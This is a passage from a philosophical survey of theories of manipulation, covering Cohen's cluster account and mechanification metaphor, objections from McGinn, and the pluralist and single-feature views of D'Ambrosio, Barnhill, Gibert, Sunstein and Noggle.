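3. Getting into the target's head. A parent whose small daughter refuses to change out of her pajamas tells her that dressing faster than her parent will show that she is "truly a grown up". The parent has to know what the girl cares about.
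4. Exploiting a psychological vulnerability. In one of Noggle's examples, Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting, that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Both statements are true, and the hunger gives them their force.
5. Bypassing or subverting rational control. A seller sets a high asking price because she knows that it will drag the buyer's offer upwards, whatever the thing is worth.
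6. Nontransparency. Someone wants a colleague to be furious with Y, whom the colleague is bound to suspect. He reports a blunder and waits a few sentences before adding that Z was responsible. By then the colleague is too angry with Y for the truth to calm him fully.
7. The effect on the target. Effects that the target does not want count towards manipulation. Daily nagging that leaves someone miserable meets this criterion better than a compliment that leaves her pleased.
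8. Whether the influencer acts for his own sake. A person who flatters an acquaintance to get help is serving himself. A person who hurries a dithering friend into the choice that the friend will make anyway, before the chance disappears, is not.
9. Making the target a pawn in a grand plan. Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D. She persuades her to choose B, then C, and finally D, with reasonable arguments at each step, and Gabby never learns that there was a plan.
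10. A low baseline expectation of influence. Customers in a car showroom expect a sales pitch, and mourners at a funeral do not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists only six of Cohen's ten criteria. It leaves out the intensity of the intention, the effect on rational control, the influencer's own benefit and the grand plan. The omission of rational control matters most for comparing theories, because readers of the shorter list won't see that Cohen keeps the popular idea of bypassing reason as one of his criteria.

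Cohen's criteria concern the influencer, the method, the target and the situation, so they can cover facts that a list of mechanisms leaves out. For example, David does worse on the criteria of expectation and vulnerability when he approaches Dina, who is interested in him and has not asked for advice, than when she comes to him with a question.

The criteria also overlap. An influencer who exploits someone's fear of rejection has usually got into her head to do it, so counting the criteria may count one fact twice. Secrecy and grand plans overlap too, because most plans that use people as pawns depend on those people not knowing about them. The number of criteria met is therefore at best a rough guide to how manipulative an influence is.

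### How people recognise manipulation

In ordinary conversation, reasons come mixed with tone, timing, charm and emphasis. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) argues that it makes little sense to identify manipulation by looking for influence that is not argument, because argument and other forms of influence are so interwoven. Most of these mixtures are unremarkable, but as certain features of an influence gradually change, it can reach a threshold at which people start to see it as manipulation.

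A series of acts can become manipulative without any step adding a feature that every case of manipulation has. For example, suppose a customer smiles at a clerk. On the next visit she also greets him by the name on his badge. Later she admires a photograph of his children. Finally, having learned that he recently lost his mother, she mentions her own mother's illness just before asking him to waive a fee. Most people will see manipulation by the end, though they may disagree about where it began.

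Cohen holds that perception constitutes the concept of manipulation, because so many features can interact in so many ways. Which combinations of criteria count as manipulation depends on how people see them. This is a stronger claim than that people are good at spotting manipulation. A birdwatcher can recognise a wren at a glance, but its ancestry makes it a wren, so she may be mistaken. On Cohen's view, no comparable fact independent of perception makes something manipulation. The observer must still know what is going on, since the target of a well-hidden influence may notice nothing.

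According to Cohen, people see mechanification, meaning that they picture one person influencing another as someone operating a machine. He calls this a conceptual metaphor, one through which people understand one kind of thing in terms of another. For example, people understand arguments as fights, in which they attack positions and defend claims. Similarly, they describe manipulators as pushing buttons and pulling strings. The metaphor connects the psychological sense of "manipulate" with the older one, in which a worker manipulates heavy machinery.

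It suits some cases very well, such as the class that conditioned its behaviourist professor to leave his corner. In Noggle's version of the story, the professor is B. F. Skinner and ends up lecturing from the hallway. The students applied an input and got the output they wanted, without giving him any reason to move.

### When a cluster is only a long list

Suppose we replaced perception with a fixed rule that an influence is manipulation if and only if it meets at least *k* of *n* criteria. Any two cases of manipulation would then share at least 2*k* − *n* criteria, because each meets at least *k* and there are only *n* to meet. With ten criteria and a threshold of five, two cases could share none. One influence could meet only the first five criteria and another only the last five, and the rule would count both as manipulation.

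A higher threshold makes any two cases more alike but doesn't guarantee a common core. If the threshold is nine out of ten criteria, any two cases share at least eight. Yet ten cases could each lack a different criterion, and then none would be common to all ten. If the threshold is *k* out of *n*, each case can lack up to *n* − *k* criteria, so *m* cases are certain to have one in common only if *m*(*n* − *k*) is less than *n*. Every pair of cases can therefore be closely alike without any criterion being common to the whole group, just as no single fibre runs the whole length of Wittgenstein's thread.

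The rule is still a definition, since it is equivalent to 252 combinations of five criteria joined by "or". It would also be broad, with 638 of the 1,024 possible patterns of present and absent criteria qualifying. Giving the criteria different weights would change which combinations qualify, but they could still be listed. If the criteria came in degrees, a finite list might not be long enough, but "a weighted score of at least 12" would still be a necessary and sufficient condition.

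A cluster account, then, differs from a disjunctive one about what counts as manipulation only if the criteria, their weights or the threshold stay open or vary with the context. Even if they vary, the difference disappears once someone can say how, because a disjunctive rule can then include the context. Cohen's example shows how hard it might be to state such a rule. In some situations, offering money to get one's way would not seem manipulative, but offering sex would, even if the two incentives were equally strong. Between sexual partners it might be the other way round. A theorist could add a clause about couples, but Cohen's view implies that more such clauses would always be needed.

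Cluster accounts also allow some cases to be better examples of manipulation than others, which a bare list does not. But an untypical member of a category can still be a full member, as a penguin is fully a bird. Some psychologists and linguists have concluded that typicality and membership must reflect fundamentally different aspects of a concept. The psychologist Hampton replies with the Threshold Model, on which both depend on how closely something matches a prototype. Something that matches well enough to be comfortably past the threshold is clearly a member, though a closer match would be more typical. A defender of Cohen could use this model to explain why the Skinner story seems both a strange case of manipulation and a clear one.

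### An illustration with numbers

Two invented cases illustrate why the weights matter. In the first, an estate agent shows a buyer two shabby, overpriced flats before the one she hopes to sell, which then looks like a bargain. Everything she says about that flat is true. In the second, a mother who wants her adult son home for Christmas phones him every evening for a month to describe how lonely she will be. She knows he can't bear guilt, but she is open about what she wants and thinks he would enjoy the visit.

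In the table, a case scores 0 if it does not meet the criterion, 1 if it meets it to some extent, and 2 if it meets it strongly. The scoring is an illustration and not Cohen's method, since he leaves the weighing to perception.

| Criterion | Estate agent | Mother |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of intention | 2 | 1 |
| Intensity of intention | 1 | 2 |
| Getting into the target's head | 1 | 2 |
| Exploiting vulnerability | 1 | 2 |
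| Bypassing or subverting rational control | 2 | 1 |
| Nontransparency | 2 | 0 |
| Effect on the target | 1 | 2 |
| For the influencer's own sake | 2 | 1 |
| Target as pawn in a plan | 1 | 0 |
| Low expectation of influence | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 13 | 12 |
| Total if head and vulnerability count double | 15 | 16 |
| Total if rational control and nontransparency count double | 17 | 13 |

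If all the features count equally, the estate agent is slightly more manipulative than the mother. If getting into the target's head and exploiting vulnerability count double, the mother is more manipulative. If rational control and nontransparency count double instead, the agent is much more manipulative.

Even with a threshold, the verdict depends on how the features are weighted. Suppose an influence counts as manipulation when it reaches 65% of the maximum score. With equal weights, the maximum is 20, so the agent qualifies with exactly 65% and the mother falls short with 60%. If head and vulnerability count double, the maximum rises to 24. The mother then qualifies with about 67%, and the agent falls short with 62.5%. Two people could therefore agree on the facts of both cases and on all twenty scores, and still reach opposite verdicts.

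### Is mechanification a common core after all?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Cohen regards the metaphor of mechanification as "constitutive of the concept of manipulation". If all manipulation is influence that people see as operating someone like a machine, and if seeing it that way makes it manipulation, then his account seems unified, even though he says manipulation has no single common feature.

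His best reply is that mechanification describes how people see an influence, while the ten criteria describe what the influence is like. Similarly, puns, pratfalls and impressions may have nothing in common except that people find them funny, and that fact explains little about what makes them funny. Philosophers call concepts like humour response-dependent. On this reading, cases of manipulation share only the response they provoke.

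The reply is a good one, but it concedes that manipulation could still be defined as influence that people see as mechanification. That definition would explain why the cases share a name. Cohen would then have shown that the common feature is not in the influencer's methods, which is a more modest claim than that there is no common feature.

The machine metaphor may not fit every case. A drill sergeant may treat recruits like parts of a machine, but he gives his orders openly and backs them with punishment, and few people would call that manipulation. Emotional blackmail raises the opposite doubt. Irving tells Tonya that he will sulk if she does Y, and she weighs his threat against her other reasons, whereas operating a machine doesn't involve giving it reasons to weigh. Cohen could say that Irving is pushing Tonya's buttons. But if pushing buttons includes giving someone an unpleasant incentive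 that she fully understands, it also includes threatening her with a parking fine.

The account is also slightly circular. Whether people see an influence as mechanification depends partly on the kind of intention behind it, and the relevant intention is to influence "in a mechanifying way". This is harmless if the influencer can have this intention before anyone else sees the act as mechanification. Still, the idea of mechanification helps to supply one of the ten criteria as well as the metaphor that unites them.

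### Is resemblance too cheap?

McGinn argues in *Against Family Resemblance* that there are no family-resemblance concepts, because everything resembles everything else in some respect. Some dogs and clouds look like people who look like Winston Churchill, but no useful concept covers them all. Golf resembles hitting stones with a stick to clear a patch of ground, but only golf is a game. Suits made the same point about a policeman chasing a robber. If resemblance explained why people call things games, it would be puzzling that they don't call the chase a game.

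For Cohen, two influences resemble each other in the relevant way only if they meet some of the same criteria. Other similarities, such as having both taken place on a Tuesday, do not count. This answers McGinn's simplest examples, but it leaves open why these ten criteria belong on the list and others do not. Cohen could answer that they are the features that lead people to see an influence as mechanification. He would then be relying on mechanification to unify the cluster, which makes mechanification look still more like a common core. Or he could answer that they are the features competent speakers respond to. The metaphor would then explain less, and the list would be a hypothesis about how people use the word "manipulation".

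Coercion is a harder test. Consider a kidnapper who has studied a wealthy family for months and knows how the parents think. He is determined, acts for his own gain, and exploits the parents' love for their child. He gives them a part in an elaborate plan, contacts them when they don't expect it, and causes them terrible distress. He meets seven of the ten criteria, more than many manipulators do, but his ransom demand is coercion rather than manipulation.

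Cohen could say that the kidnapper both coerces and manipulates the parents, or he could require that manipulation not be coercive. With that requirement, all manipulation would share a feature, but the feature could not be its core, since honest arguments are not coercive either. The requirement would also be awkward for Cohen, who objects to the "non-coercive" clause in Gorin's definition because he thinks people cannot tell coercion from manipulation without already understanding manipulation. His most natural answer is that we don't perceive the case as manipulation, because the kidnapper seems to overpower the parents rather than operate them. In that case, how many criteria an act meets matters less than whether it fits the metaphor of operating a person.

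McGinn also points out that a concept can lack a definition without being a family-resemblance concept. Lines can be long, short, straight, squiggly, open or closed, and it is hard to say what they have in common except that they are lines. He would treat "line" as a primitive concept, one that cannot be explained in other terms. Manipulation could also be primitive. Even if all of Cohen's counterexamples succeed, they do not establish whether manipulation is a primitive concept or a cluster, and neither does his claim that people recognise manipulation by perception. Evidence would support the cluster account if it showed that people judge an influence more manipulative the more it meets the criteria, for example by being more secretive or more self-serving.

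McGinn also objects that a family-resemblance concept amounts to an uninteresting disjunction. This is true of a rule with fixed criteria, weights and threshold. An account that leaves these open avoids the objection but has its own drawback.

### Can the account settle a dispute?

Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people who silently disagree about what "manipulation" means seriously risk arguing past each other in moral debates. An account that doesn't specify how much each criterion counts seems to make this worse. One person could cite the ten criteria to argue that the mother manipulates her son and the estate agent is merely selling, while another could cite the same criteria to argue the reverse.

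The account does settle some comparisons. A mother who makes the same phone calls but also pretends to be ill scores higher on nontransparency and no lower on anything else, so she counts as more manipulative whatever positive weights the criteria have. Similarly, an estate agent who told the buyer why she was showing the first two flats would count as less manipulative than one who kept quiet. These results assume that each criterion always counts in the same direction, which may not hold if the criteria interact as freely as Cohen thinks.

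When neither of two cases ranks higher on every criterion, the list can still help people see where they disagree. One may care most about secrecy and the other about the use of a person's weaknesses, and they can then argue about which matters more. In a note to *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen says he expects agreement about paradigm examples and thinks some disagreement about the rest is legitimate. If ordinary usage is unsettled, an account that settled every case would misdescribe it.

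This reply fits poorly with Cohen's criticism of other theories. He faults Gorin's definition for making people rely on a prior sense of what manipulation is, yet his own account relies on perception to decide which combinations of features count. Cohen can respond that Gorin promised a definition, whereas he promises none. But if dependence on prior understanding is a serious defect in a definition, it is not obvious why it should be a virtue in a cluster account. By offering a cluster instead of a definition, Cohen is more honest about the limits of his account, but the account then rules out very little.

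### From no common feature to no common wrong

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen also argues that manipulation is not *pro tanto* wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He argues that it is not inherently bad either. People use it as a "social lubricant" that helps them cooperate and get past psychological barriers where reasoning would fail or backfire.

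The paper is part of a debate in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. De Marco and Davies announced the debate in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*. In the September 2026 issue, Cohen and Noggle are each to present a theory and comment on the other's. Responses from four more writers are to follow in March 2027.

The argument about wrongness needs more than the absence of a common feature. Suppose that manipulation requires at least five of ten criteria, and that six of the ten each make an influence *pro tanto* wrong. Only four criteria are not wrong-making, so every case of manipulation must meet at least one that is. All manipulation would then be *pro tanto* wrong, even though no single wrong-making feature was present in every case.

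To block this possibility, Cohen needs a clear case of manipulation with no wrong-making feature. The social lubricants are the obvious candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly. A host might ask a shy guest to help in the kitchen because she knows he will relax once he feels useful. It is hard to see anything wrong with this, but many people would also hesitate to call it manipulation. Because his account has no clear boundaries, Cohen has little with which to persuade them.

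## Working without one definition: several concepts, several wrongs

Two people who disagree about whether the host manipulates her shy guest may not need to settle the matter, since they could still agree that she does him no wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of writer who do without a definition. "Principled" non-definitionalists, such as Ackerman and Cohen, argue that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture the concept. "Pragmatic" ones doubt that anyone will find a definition, or take no view on whether anyone will, and look for ways to do other work in the meantime. The entry puts Anne Barnhill, Sophie Gibert and Cass Sunstein in the second group.

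A successful definition would refute the principled view. It would matter less to the pragmatists, who could welcome it and still say that ethics and law did not need to wait for it. In *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, D'Ambrosio holds that manipulation has many good definitions and that none of them is the correct one, a position that fits neither group neatly.

### A bundle of concepts

D'Ambrosio came to this view after defending his own definition of manipulation as, roughly, intentional and covertly non-cooperative influence, in which the manipulator poses as a cooperative partner to gain something at the target's expense. His audiences rejected it for different reasons. Some objected that it required manipulation to be intentional, some that it required deception, and some that it excluded manipulation for the target's own good (he says it doesn't). No revision would have satisfied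 them all, and he concluded that he and his critics were using several closely related concepts that share one word.

In a simple model of how this could happen, all the acceptable definitions agree that manipulation is a kind of non-coercive influence. They differ only over whether the influencer must act intentionally, whether the influence must be hidden, and whether it must be bad for the target. Including or omitting each of these three requirements gives eight definitions. A con man who meets all three manipulates his victim under all eight. Someone who openly and deliberately makes a friend feel guilty, in a way that is bad for the friend, manipulates the friend under only the four that don't require the influence to be hidden.

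The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Without that intention, she manipulates them on only four of the eight definitions. If the relatives also see clearly how the presents affect them, she manipulates them on only two.

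A critic who offers Joan as a counterexample to a definition that requires intention is relying on one of the other definitions, and the two sides may agree about everything Joan did and felt. D'Ambrosio thinks many counterexamples in philosophy fail in this way. Some would still succeed. For example, a definition that counted a mugger's "your money or your life" as manipulation would be wrong, because all eight definitions exclude coercion.

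People can also agree only in words. Two people who both say that companies must not manipulate their customers may have different rules in mind, and they may not find out until an unusual case comes up.

D'Ambrosio distinguishes this from ordinary vagueness. People who hesitate over "bald" are unsure how much hair loss is enough, whereas his candidate definitions differ in whether they require a given feature at all, and each could be perfectly precise. Ackerman's combinatorial vagueness is closer, since it also involves several features, but she describes one concept with an unsettled boundary.

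"Manipulation" is not ambiguous in the way "bank" is. Linguists test for this kind of ambiguity by making one use of a word serve two senses at once. "The bank holds my savings and floods every spring" sounds like a joke, but "Irving manipulated Tonya with a lie and his mother with a sulk" does not. D'Ambrosio notes that "manipulation" does not typically come out as having separate senses on such tests. This counts against the view that trickery and pressure share a name by accident, as river banks and savings banks do, but less against D'Ambrosio's view, since its concepts overlap heavily.

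D'Ambrosio finds the closest parallel in what Friedrich Waismann called "open texture". However carefully people define a word, they will meet cases they did not foresee and have to decide whether the word applies. He thinks they should choose the definition that best serves their purpose.

One objection is that competent English speakers must already know what "manipulation" means, so there is a right answer for philosophers to find. D'Ambrosio replies that speakers often differ, even over simple words. In samples of more than 300 English speakers, he found significant disagreement over whether someone who hallucinates a tiger *sees* a tiger. Another objection is that "manipulation" might work like "gold" and refer to whatever essential property the standard examples share. He answers that the standard examples fit nearly all the definitions, so we cannot use them to choose one.

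D'Ambrosio's claim that the definitions agree about ordinary cases is harder to defend. Nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail are ordinary forms of manipulation, yet definitions based on trickery and definitions based on pressure disagree about them. His own definition requires something covert, so it seems to exclude a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. He could remove from the bundle any definition that misses such familiar tactics, but he might then have to remove his own. The bundle view works best for disputes over intention or paternalism, and is much less useful for defending a theory that misses a whole class of everyday examples.

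### Barnhill on what prompts the charge

In 2014 Barnhill also proposed a definition of manipulation: directly influencing people's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for those states, in ways that are typically not in their self-interest. In 2022, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, she doubted that improving such definitions was the best way for philosophers to help with the ethics of online influence.

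One of Barnhill's examples is Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign, which built a database of people who might vote for him, recorded which issues each cared about most, and sent them information about his positions on those issues. Barnhill stipulates that everything in the messages was true. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, this was not psychological manipulation, because the messages worked through the voters' understanding. On Sunstein's, it depends on whether voters who think about only a few of a candidate's policies are reflecting enough. On Noggle's 1996 account, it depends on how well informed a voter ought to be, at least in the campaign's view. The definitions disagree, and applying Sunstein's or Noggle's requires first answering a hard question about what democracy demands of voters.

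Barnhill gives three reasons for not starting with "Is it manipulation?" Philosophers are unlikely to agree on a definition, so those who advise policymakers will apply different ones and may confuse matters. The answer is also not very important in practice, because people need to know whether an influence is a problem, why, and who should do something about it. Finally, a tidy definition may exclude influences that deserve attention.

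An ethicist who examines only manipulative influences might have to ignore an advertisement that Donald Trump's political team ran before the 2018 congressional elections. The advertisement combined pictures of a caravan of Central American migrants with clips of a Mexican immigrant who had killed two police officers. Noggle's 1996 account makes manipulation depend on which emotions the influencer thinks are appropriate. If the people who made the advertisement sincerely thought that viewers should fear the migrants, then on this account they did not manipulate anyone.

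Barnhill advises people to identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation, and then ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. In Trump's advertisement, one such feature is the appeal to fear of Latino immigrants as a group. Another is the suggestion that a stricter asylum policy would have kept the killer out, which is false because he had entered the country illegally. In Obama's campaign, the feature is the selection of what each voter saw. People can discuss each of these features without a theory of manipulation. Barnhill still finds the theories useful as a guide to what might be wrong with an influence.

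This method depends on somebody making the charge, so it will tend to miss the most successful manipulators, whose targets may never notice enough to complain. Examining features one at a time may also be a mistake. The customer who learns a clerk's name, admires his children's photograph and mentions her mother's illness may do nothing objectionable in any single act. If Cohen is right that features interact, Barnhill's question has to be about the whole combination. She can allow that, but the "specific feature" may then be nearly as hard to describe as manipulation itself.

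### Gibert's reductive view

Gibert's *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023) sets the definition aside for a different reason. She thinks nothing about manipulation itself makes it wrong. In her introduction, which appears in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she describes the usual explanation, that manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the target's practical reasoning.

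Her argument relies on cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse without, in her view, doing anything wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, sets several of them out:

- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that their high prices make him willing to pay more for a sweater.
- A lawyer picks an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man, to win over the jury.
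- A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he will take foolish risks.
- A police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity.

If worse reasoning were what made manipulation wrong, there should be something wrong in all of these cases, even if other considerations outweighed it. Gibert thinks there isn't, and infers that wrongful manipulation must involve something more. She proposes that it infringes one of the target's other rights against interference. On this view, a swindler wrongs his victim by getting her money without valid consent, and a doctor who tricks a patient into an operation infringes the patient's right to decide what happens to his body. The manipulation explains how they committed these wrongs, but isn't a further wrong itself.

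Parmer replies that several of the cases are morally controversial, since many people object to manipulative tactics in court or in negotiations. Where such tactics are acceptable, the conventions of a competition that benefits everyone may explain why, much as the rules of boxing explain why a boxer may hit an opponent. Manipulation could then still be wrong by default, meaning unless something special justifies or excuses it.

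Gibert also points out that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology. But as Parmer says, nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, and locking people up is normally wrong. Parmer's reply is a good answer about the hostage taker, who has forfeited some of his rights, but it doesn't help with the customer, who hasn't forfeited any by coming in for a sweater.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges Gibert to find an infringed right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and to give independent reasons for thinking that the right exists. Without such reasons, she could invent a right whenever she needed one.

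In a case of this kind that Gibert discusses, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have. This objection seems a little harsh, since most people already accept some right of this sort. But Gibert would have to explain why poker players may mislead each other and Molly may not mislead Tom.

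It is harder to identify a right that was violated when nobody is misled. Suppose a woman wants her brother to sell the house they inherited, and he has heard all her reasons. She brings up the sale only late at night, when she knows he is exhausted, and always after getting out photographs of their dead mother. She says nothing false, makes no threat and gives him no new reason to sell. Many people would say she wrongs him. Yet she is entitled to talk to her brother, look at the photographs and mention the house, and he is free to end the conversation.

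Gibert could say that the brother has a right not to have his grief exploited, but this looks like a right against manipulation under another name. A more promising answer is that his sister is unkind but doesn't wrong him, though this means that his most natural complaint, "You're manipulating me", is mistaken. Parmer argues that Gibert must then explain why so many people make this mistake.

Massimo Renzo also criticises Gibert's view in *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025). He holds that manipulators turn a person's ability to act for reasons against itself and use it for their own ends. On that theory, the sister wrongs her brother by the way she influences him, so we don't need a second right to explain the wrong.

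Gibert hopes that her view will let philosophers stop arguing about definitions and study rights instead. Parmer doubts that they can separate the two. If an analysis showed that all manipulation has some feature that wrongs its target, that would be a good reason to believe in a right against being manipulated. Gibert's list of rights therefore depends partly on the debate about definitions.

### Sunstein's approximate definition

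Sunstein believes in a right against manipulation, but in *Manipulation* (2025) he doubts that any single definition will cover all the cases. He offers two quite different accounts, acknowledges that there are others, and says his preferred definitions are meant to capture only a set of important cases. He also separates the question of what manipulation is from whether it is wrong, since a doctor might rightly manipulate a patient who is in danger.

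Sunstein's working definition comes from his earlier paper *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, which counts a statement or action as manipulative if it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering every influence other than argument. As Barnhill explains, someone who shouts "ouch!" at a person who has stepped on her toe may make him feel bad without engaging his deliberation at all, but the situation doesn't call for deliberation.

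In one of the test cases in Sunstein's book, a beach hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night!" without mentioning compulsory fees of $90. A guest who chooses it over a $250 hotel with no fees will pay $290, before tax, for what looked like the cheaper room. The advertisement spoils the comparison the guest is trying to make. In another test case, a father urges his adult child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising the child and how little time he may have left. He may be manipulative too, but few people would want a court to decide whether he is.

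The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sunstein wants a legal right against only some forms of manipulation. He argues that an approximate definition is enough for this purpose if it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate. A legislature could forbid the hotel's pricing and leave the father alone without settling whether they do the same kind of thing. In Sunstein's *Manipulation As Theft*, the case for a moral right does not depend on a single ethical theory. Kantians can support the right because manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency, and those who care about welfare can support it because manipulators substitute their own choices for those of the people who probably know most about their own lives.

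A company has to know in advance what the law forbids, but two lawyers could easily disagree about how much deliberation is "sufficient" when someone books a hotel room. Sunstein could answer that courts already interpret terms such as "reasonable care" case by case. A legislature could also write a narrower rule, for instance that the first price a customer sees must include all compulsory fees. Such a rule would be clear, but it would neither mention manipulation nor need to define it. The general definition would then help lawmakers decide which rules to write, and would be least reliable where no specific rule existed. A more drastic proposal is to replace the word "manipulation" with a set of narrower terms.

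### Many mechanisms, many concepts, many wrongs

People who say that manipulation is not one thing could mean that it works in many ways, that the word expresses many concepts, or that manipulators commit many kinds of wrong. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the other two.

The variety of Irving's tactics is not enough to show that "manipulation" has several meanings, or that his tactics are wrong for different reasons. Poisoning also has many mechanisms. Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, while carbon monoxide stops the blood from carrying it. Yet poisoning is still one concept, and murdering someone with cyanide wrongs them in the same way as murdering them with carbon monoxide.

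There can also be many concepts and only one mechanism. Suppose one group of speakers uses "guilt-tripping" only for deliberate attempts to make people feel guilty, and another group also uses it for Joan's presents. They have two concepts, but the influence works through guilt in every case. Both groups might also object to that influence for the same reason.

Lying is one concept with one mechanism, but lies can wrong people in many ways. A dealer who lies about a car's mileage defrauds a stranger. A man who lies to his wife about where he spent the night betrays her. Both create a false belief by saying something untrue. The dealer owes his customer a refund, but money would hardly make up for the husband's betrayal.

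"Many wrongs" can mean that one act is wrong for several reasons or that different acts are wrong for different reasons. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong, one based on respect for persons and one on welfare, which could both apply to the same act. Gibert's view allows the reason to vary from case to case, depending on which right the manipulator infringes. Cohen's claim that no wrong-making feature is present in every case also leaves room for manipulation that wrongs nobody.

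Jongepier and Klenk (2022) argue in *Online manipulation* that if no necessary condition is common to all manipulation, there cannot be the same moral reason against all of it. This is right if the cases share no relevant feature at all. But they could share one even if every definition fails, because a feature can be present in every case without being what makes it manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Greenspan's suggestion that immoral manipulation breaks the terms of the relationship between influencer and target. All wrongful manipulation could do this, but coercion can too, so breaking those terms would not define manipulation.

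The three claims also need different evidence. Psychologists can find out how many mechanisms there are, and studies of how people use the word can help show how many concepts it expresses, but only moral argument can establish how many wrongs there are. Barnhill's and Sunstein's proposals do not depend on any of these results, since they would still make sense if all manipulation turned out to involve one mechanism, one concept and one wrong.

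## The case for a single underlying feature

Several philosophers think that manipulation has a common core, and that people who settle for a list or a cluster stopped looking for it too soon. One of their two main arguments starts from the fact that a single word covers all these tactics, and the other from the fact that people object to all of them.

### One word for trickery and pressure

Lying to Tonya works quite differently from threatening to sulk, yet people call both manipulative. In a passage Cohen quotes, Noggle writes that this "cries out for explanation".

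The way people use the word strengthens the argument. Rudinow reported in 1978 that everyone he spoke to knew at once what he meant by manipulation between people and had examples ready. People also apply the word to tactics they have never met before. When shopping websites began to show countdown timers that restart as soon as they reach zero, nobody had to explain that this could be manipulative. If people had learned only a list of tactics, they would have had to wait for someone to extend it. People also exclude some kinds of influence, and hardly anyone calls a friendly pat on the shoulder manipulation, though it is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. People seem to be responding to something the tactics share, even if they can't say what it is.

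In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle grants that there may be two irreducible kinds of manipulation. He thinks we should accept this only reluctantly, after an honest search for something they have in common.

A pluralist can reply that one word can come to cover different kinds of thing. Jade, for example, is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemical composition. Carvers gave them one name because both are tough and often green, and both take a fine polish. Speakers may likewise have called trickery "manipulation" because it seemed like working a machine, and then extended the word to pressure for the same reason. But the example also supports the single-feature view, because toughness and colour are real similarities that explain the shared name. A pluralist who compares trickery and pressure to the two kinds of jade still has to say how trickery and pressure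 are similar.

### One kind of complaint

Christian Coons and Michael Weber, who edited a 2014 collection of essays on manipulation, observed that people's moral response to manipulation is fairly uniform: they treat it as a suspect way to influence anyone. In Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), Klenk uses this observation against what he calls "laundry list" theories, which allow that two kinds of manipulation may have nothing in common. He argues that if so, we have no reason to expect both kinds to deserve the same basic moral response. He thinks this also becomes a legal problem when a rule bans or punishes manipulation as such.

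A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why our unease about manipulation is hard to explain by pointing to harm. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He helps her, and he is probably right to do it. Still, it seems he should have used another way if there was one. This reservation seems to apply whether he lied or threatened to sulk, so it isn't specifically about lying. A theory on which both tactics share a troubling feature can easily explain this.

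This argument is weaker than the one about the word. "Manipulative" is already a criticism, so people who call an act manipulative will tend to disapprove of it. To show that the response is uniform, someone would have to describe the acts without using the word. Cohen also thinks there is nothing wrong with much everyday manipulation, and Gibert traces the wrong to whichever right the manipulator infringes.

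Even a uniform response can have different causes. Slugs, bindweed and late frost all dismay gardeners, though they have little in common except that they ruin gardens. If manipulation is similar, we should look for the common feature in what it does to the target rather than in the tactics themselves.

### How to tell a common feature from a label

Burning, rusting and breathing look very different, but all of them involve oxygen combining with something else. This shared process explains why a flame goes out in a sealed jar and why a mouse dies there. It also helps explain cases that nobody had in mind at the start, such as a cut apple, which turns brown through oxidation and does so more slowly when kept away from air. By contrast, we could infer nothing about the chemistry of a third green stone from the fact that jewellers call it "jade".

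This suggests a test for theories of manipulation. A real common feature should explain why the familiar marks of manipulation matter, and also when they don't. Secrecy, for example, usually makes an influence more manipulative, but a teacher who secretly airs a classroom before an exam to help the pupils think more clearly isn't manipulating them. A good theory should also let us work out whether tactics its author didn't consider are manipulative, without requiring us to decide that beforehand.

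"Being either trickery or pressure" fails on both counts. A proposal from the political theorist Sapir Handelman, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probably does too. It places manipulation in a space bounded by rational persuasion, outright lying and coercion, with a further dimension for how much control the influencer has. This shows how manipulation is related to other kinds of influence, but it doesn't explain why everything in the middle should count as one thing.

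### Noggle: manipulation induces mistakes

Noggle began in 1996 with the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can meet or fall short of a standard. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is focused on something that matters less to the choice. In his view, to manipulate people is to try to move one of these states away from its ideal setting, as if by adjusting a lever.

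In this version, the relevant setting is the one the manipulator thinks is ideal, just as a liar is someone who says what he himself believes to be false. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) is named for this feature of the theory. Jason Hanna and others hold instead that the target's state must actually be faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

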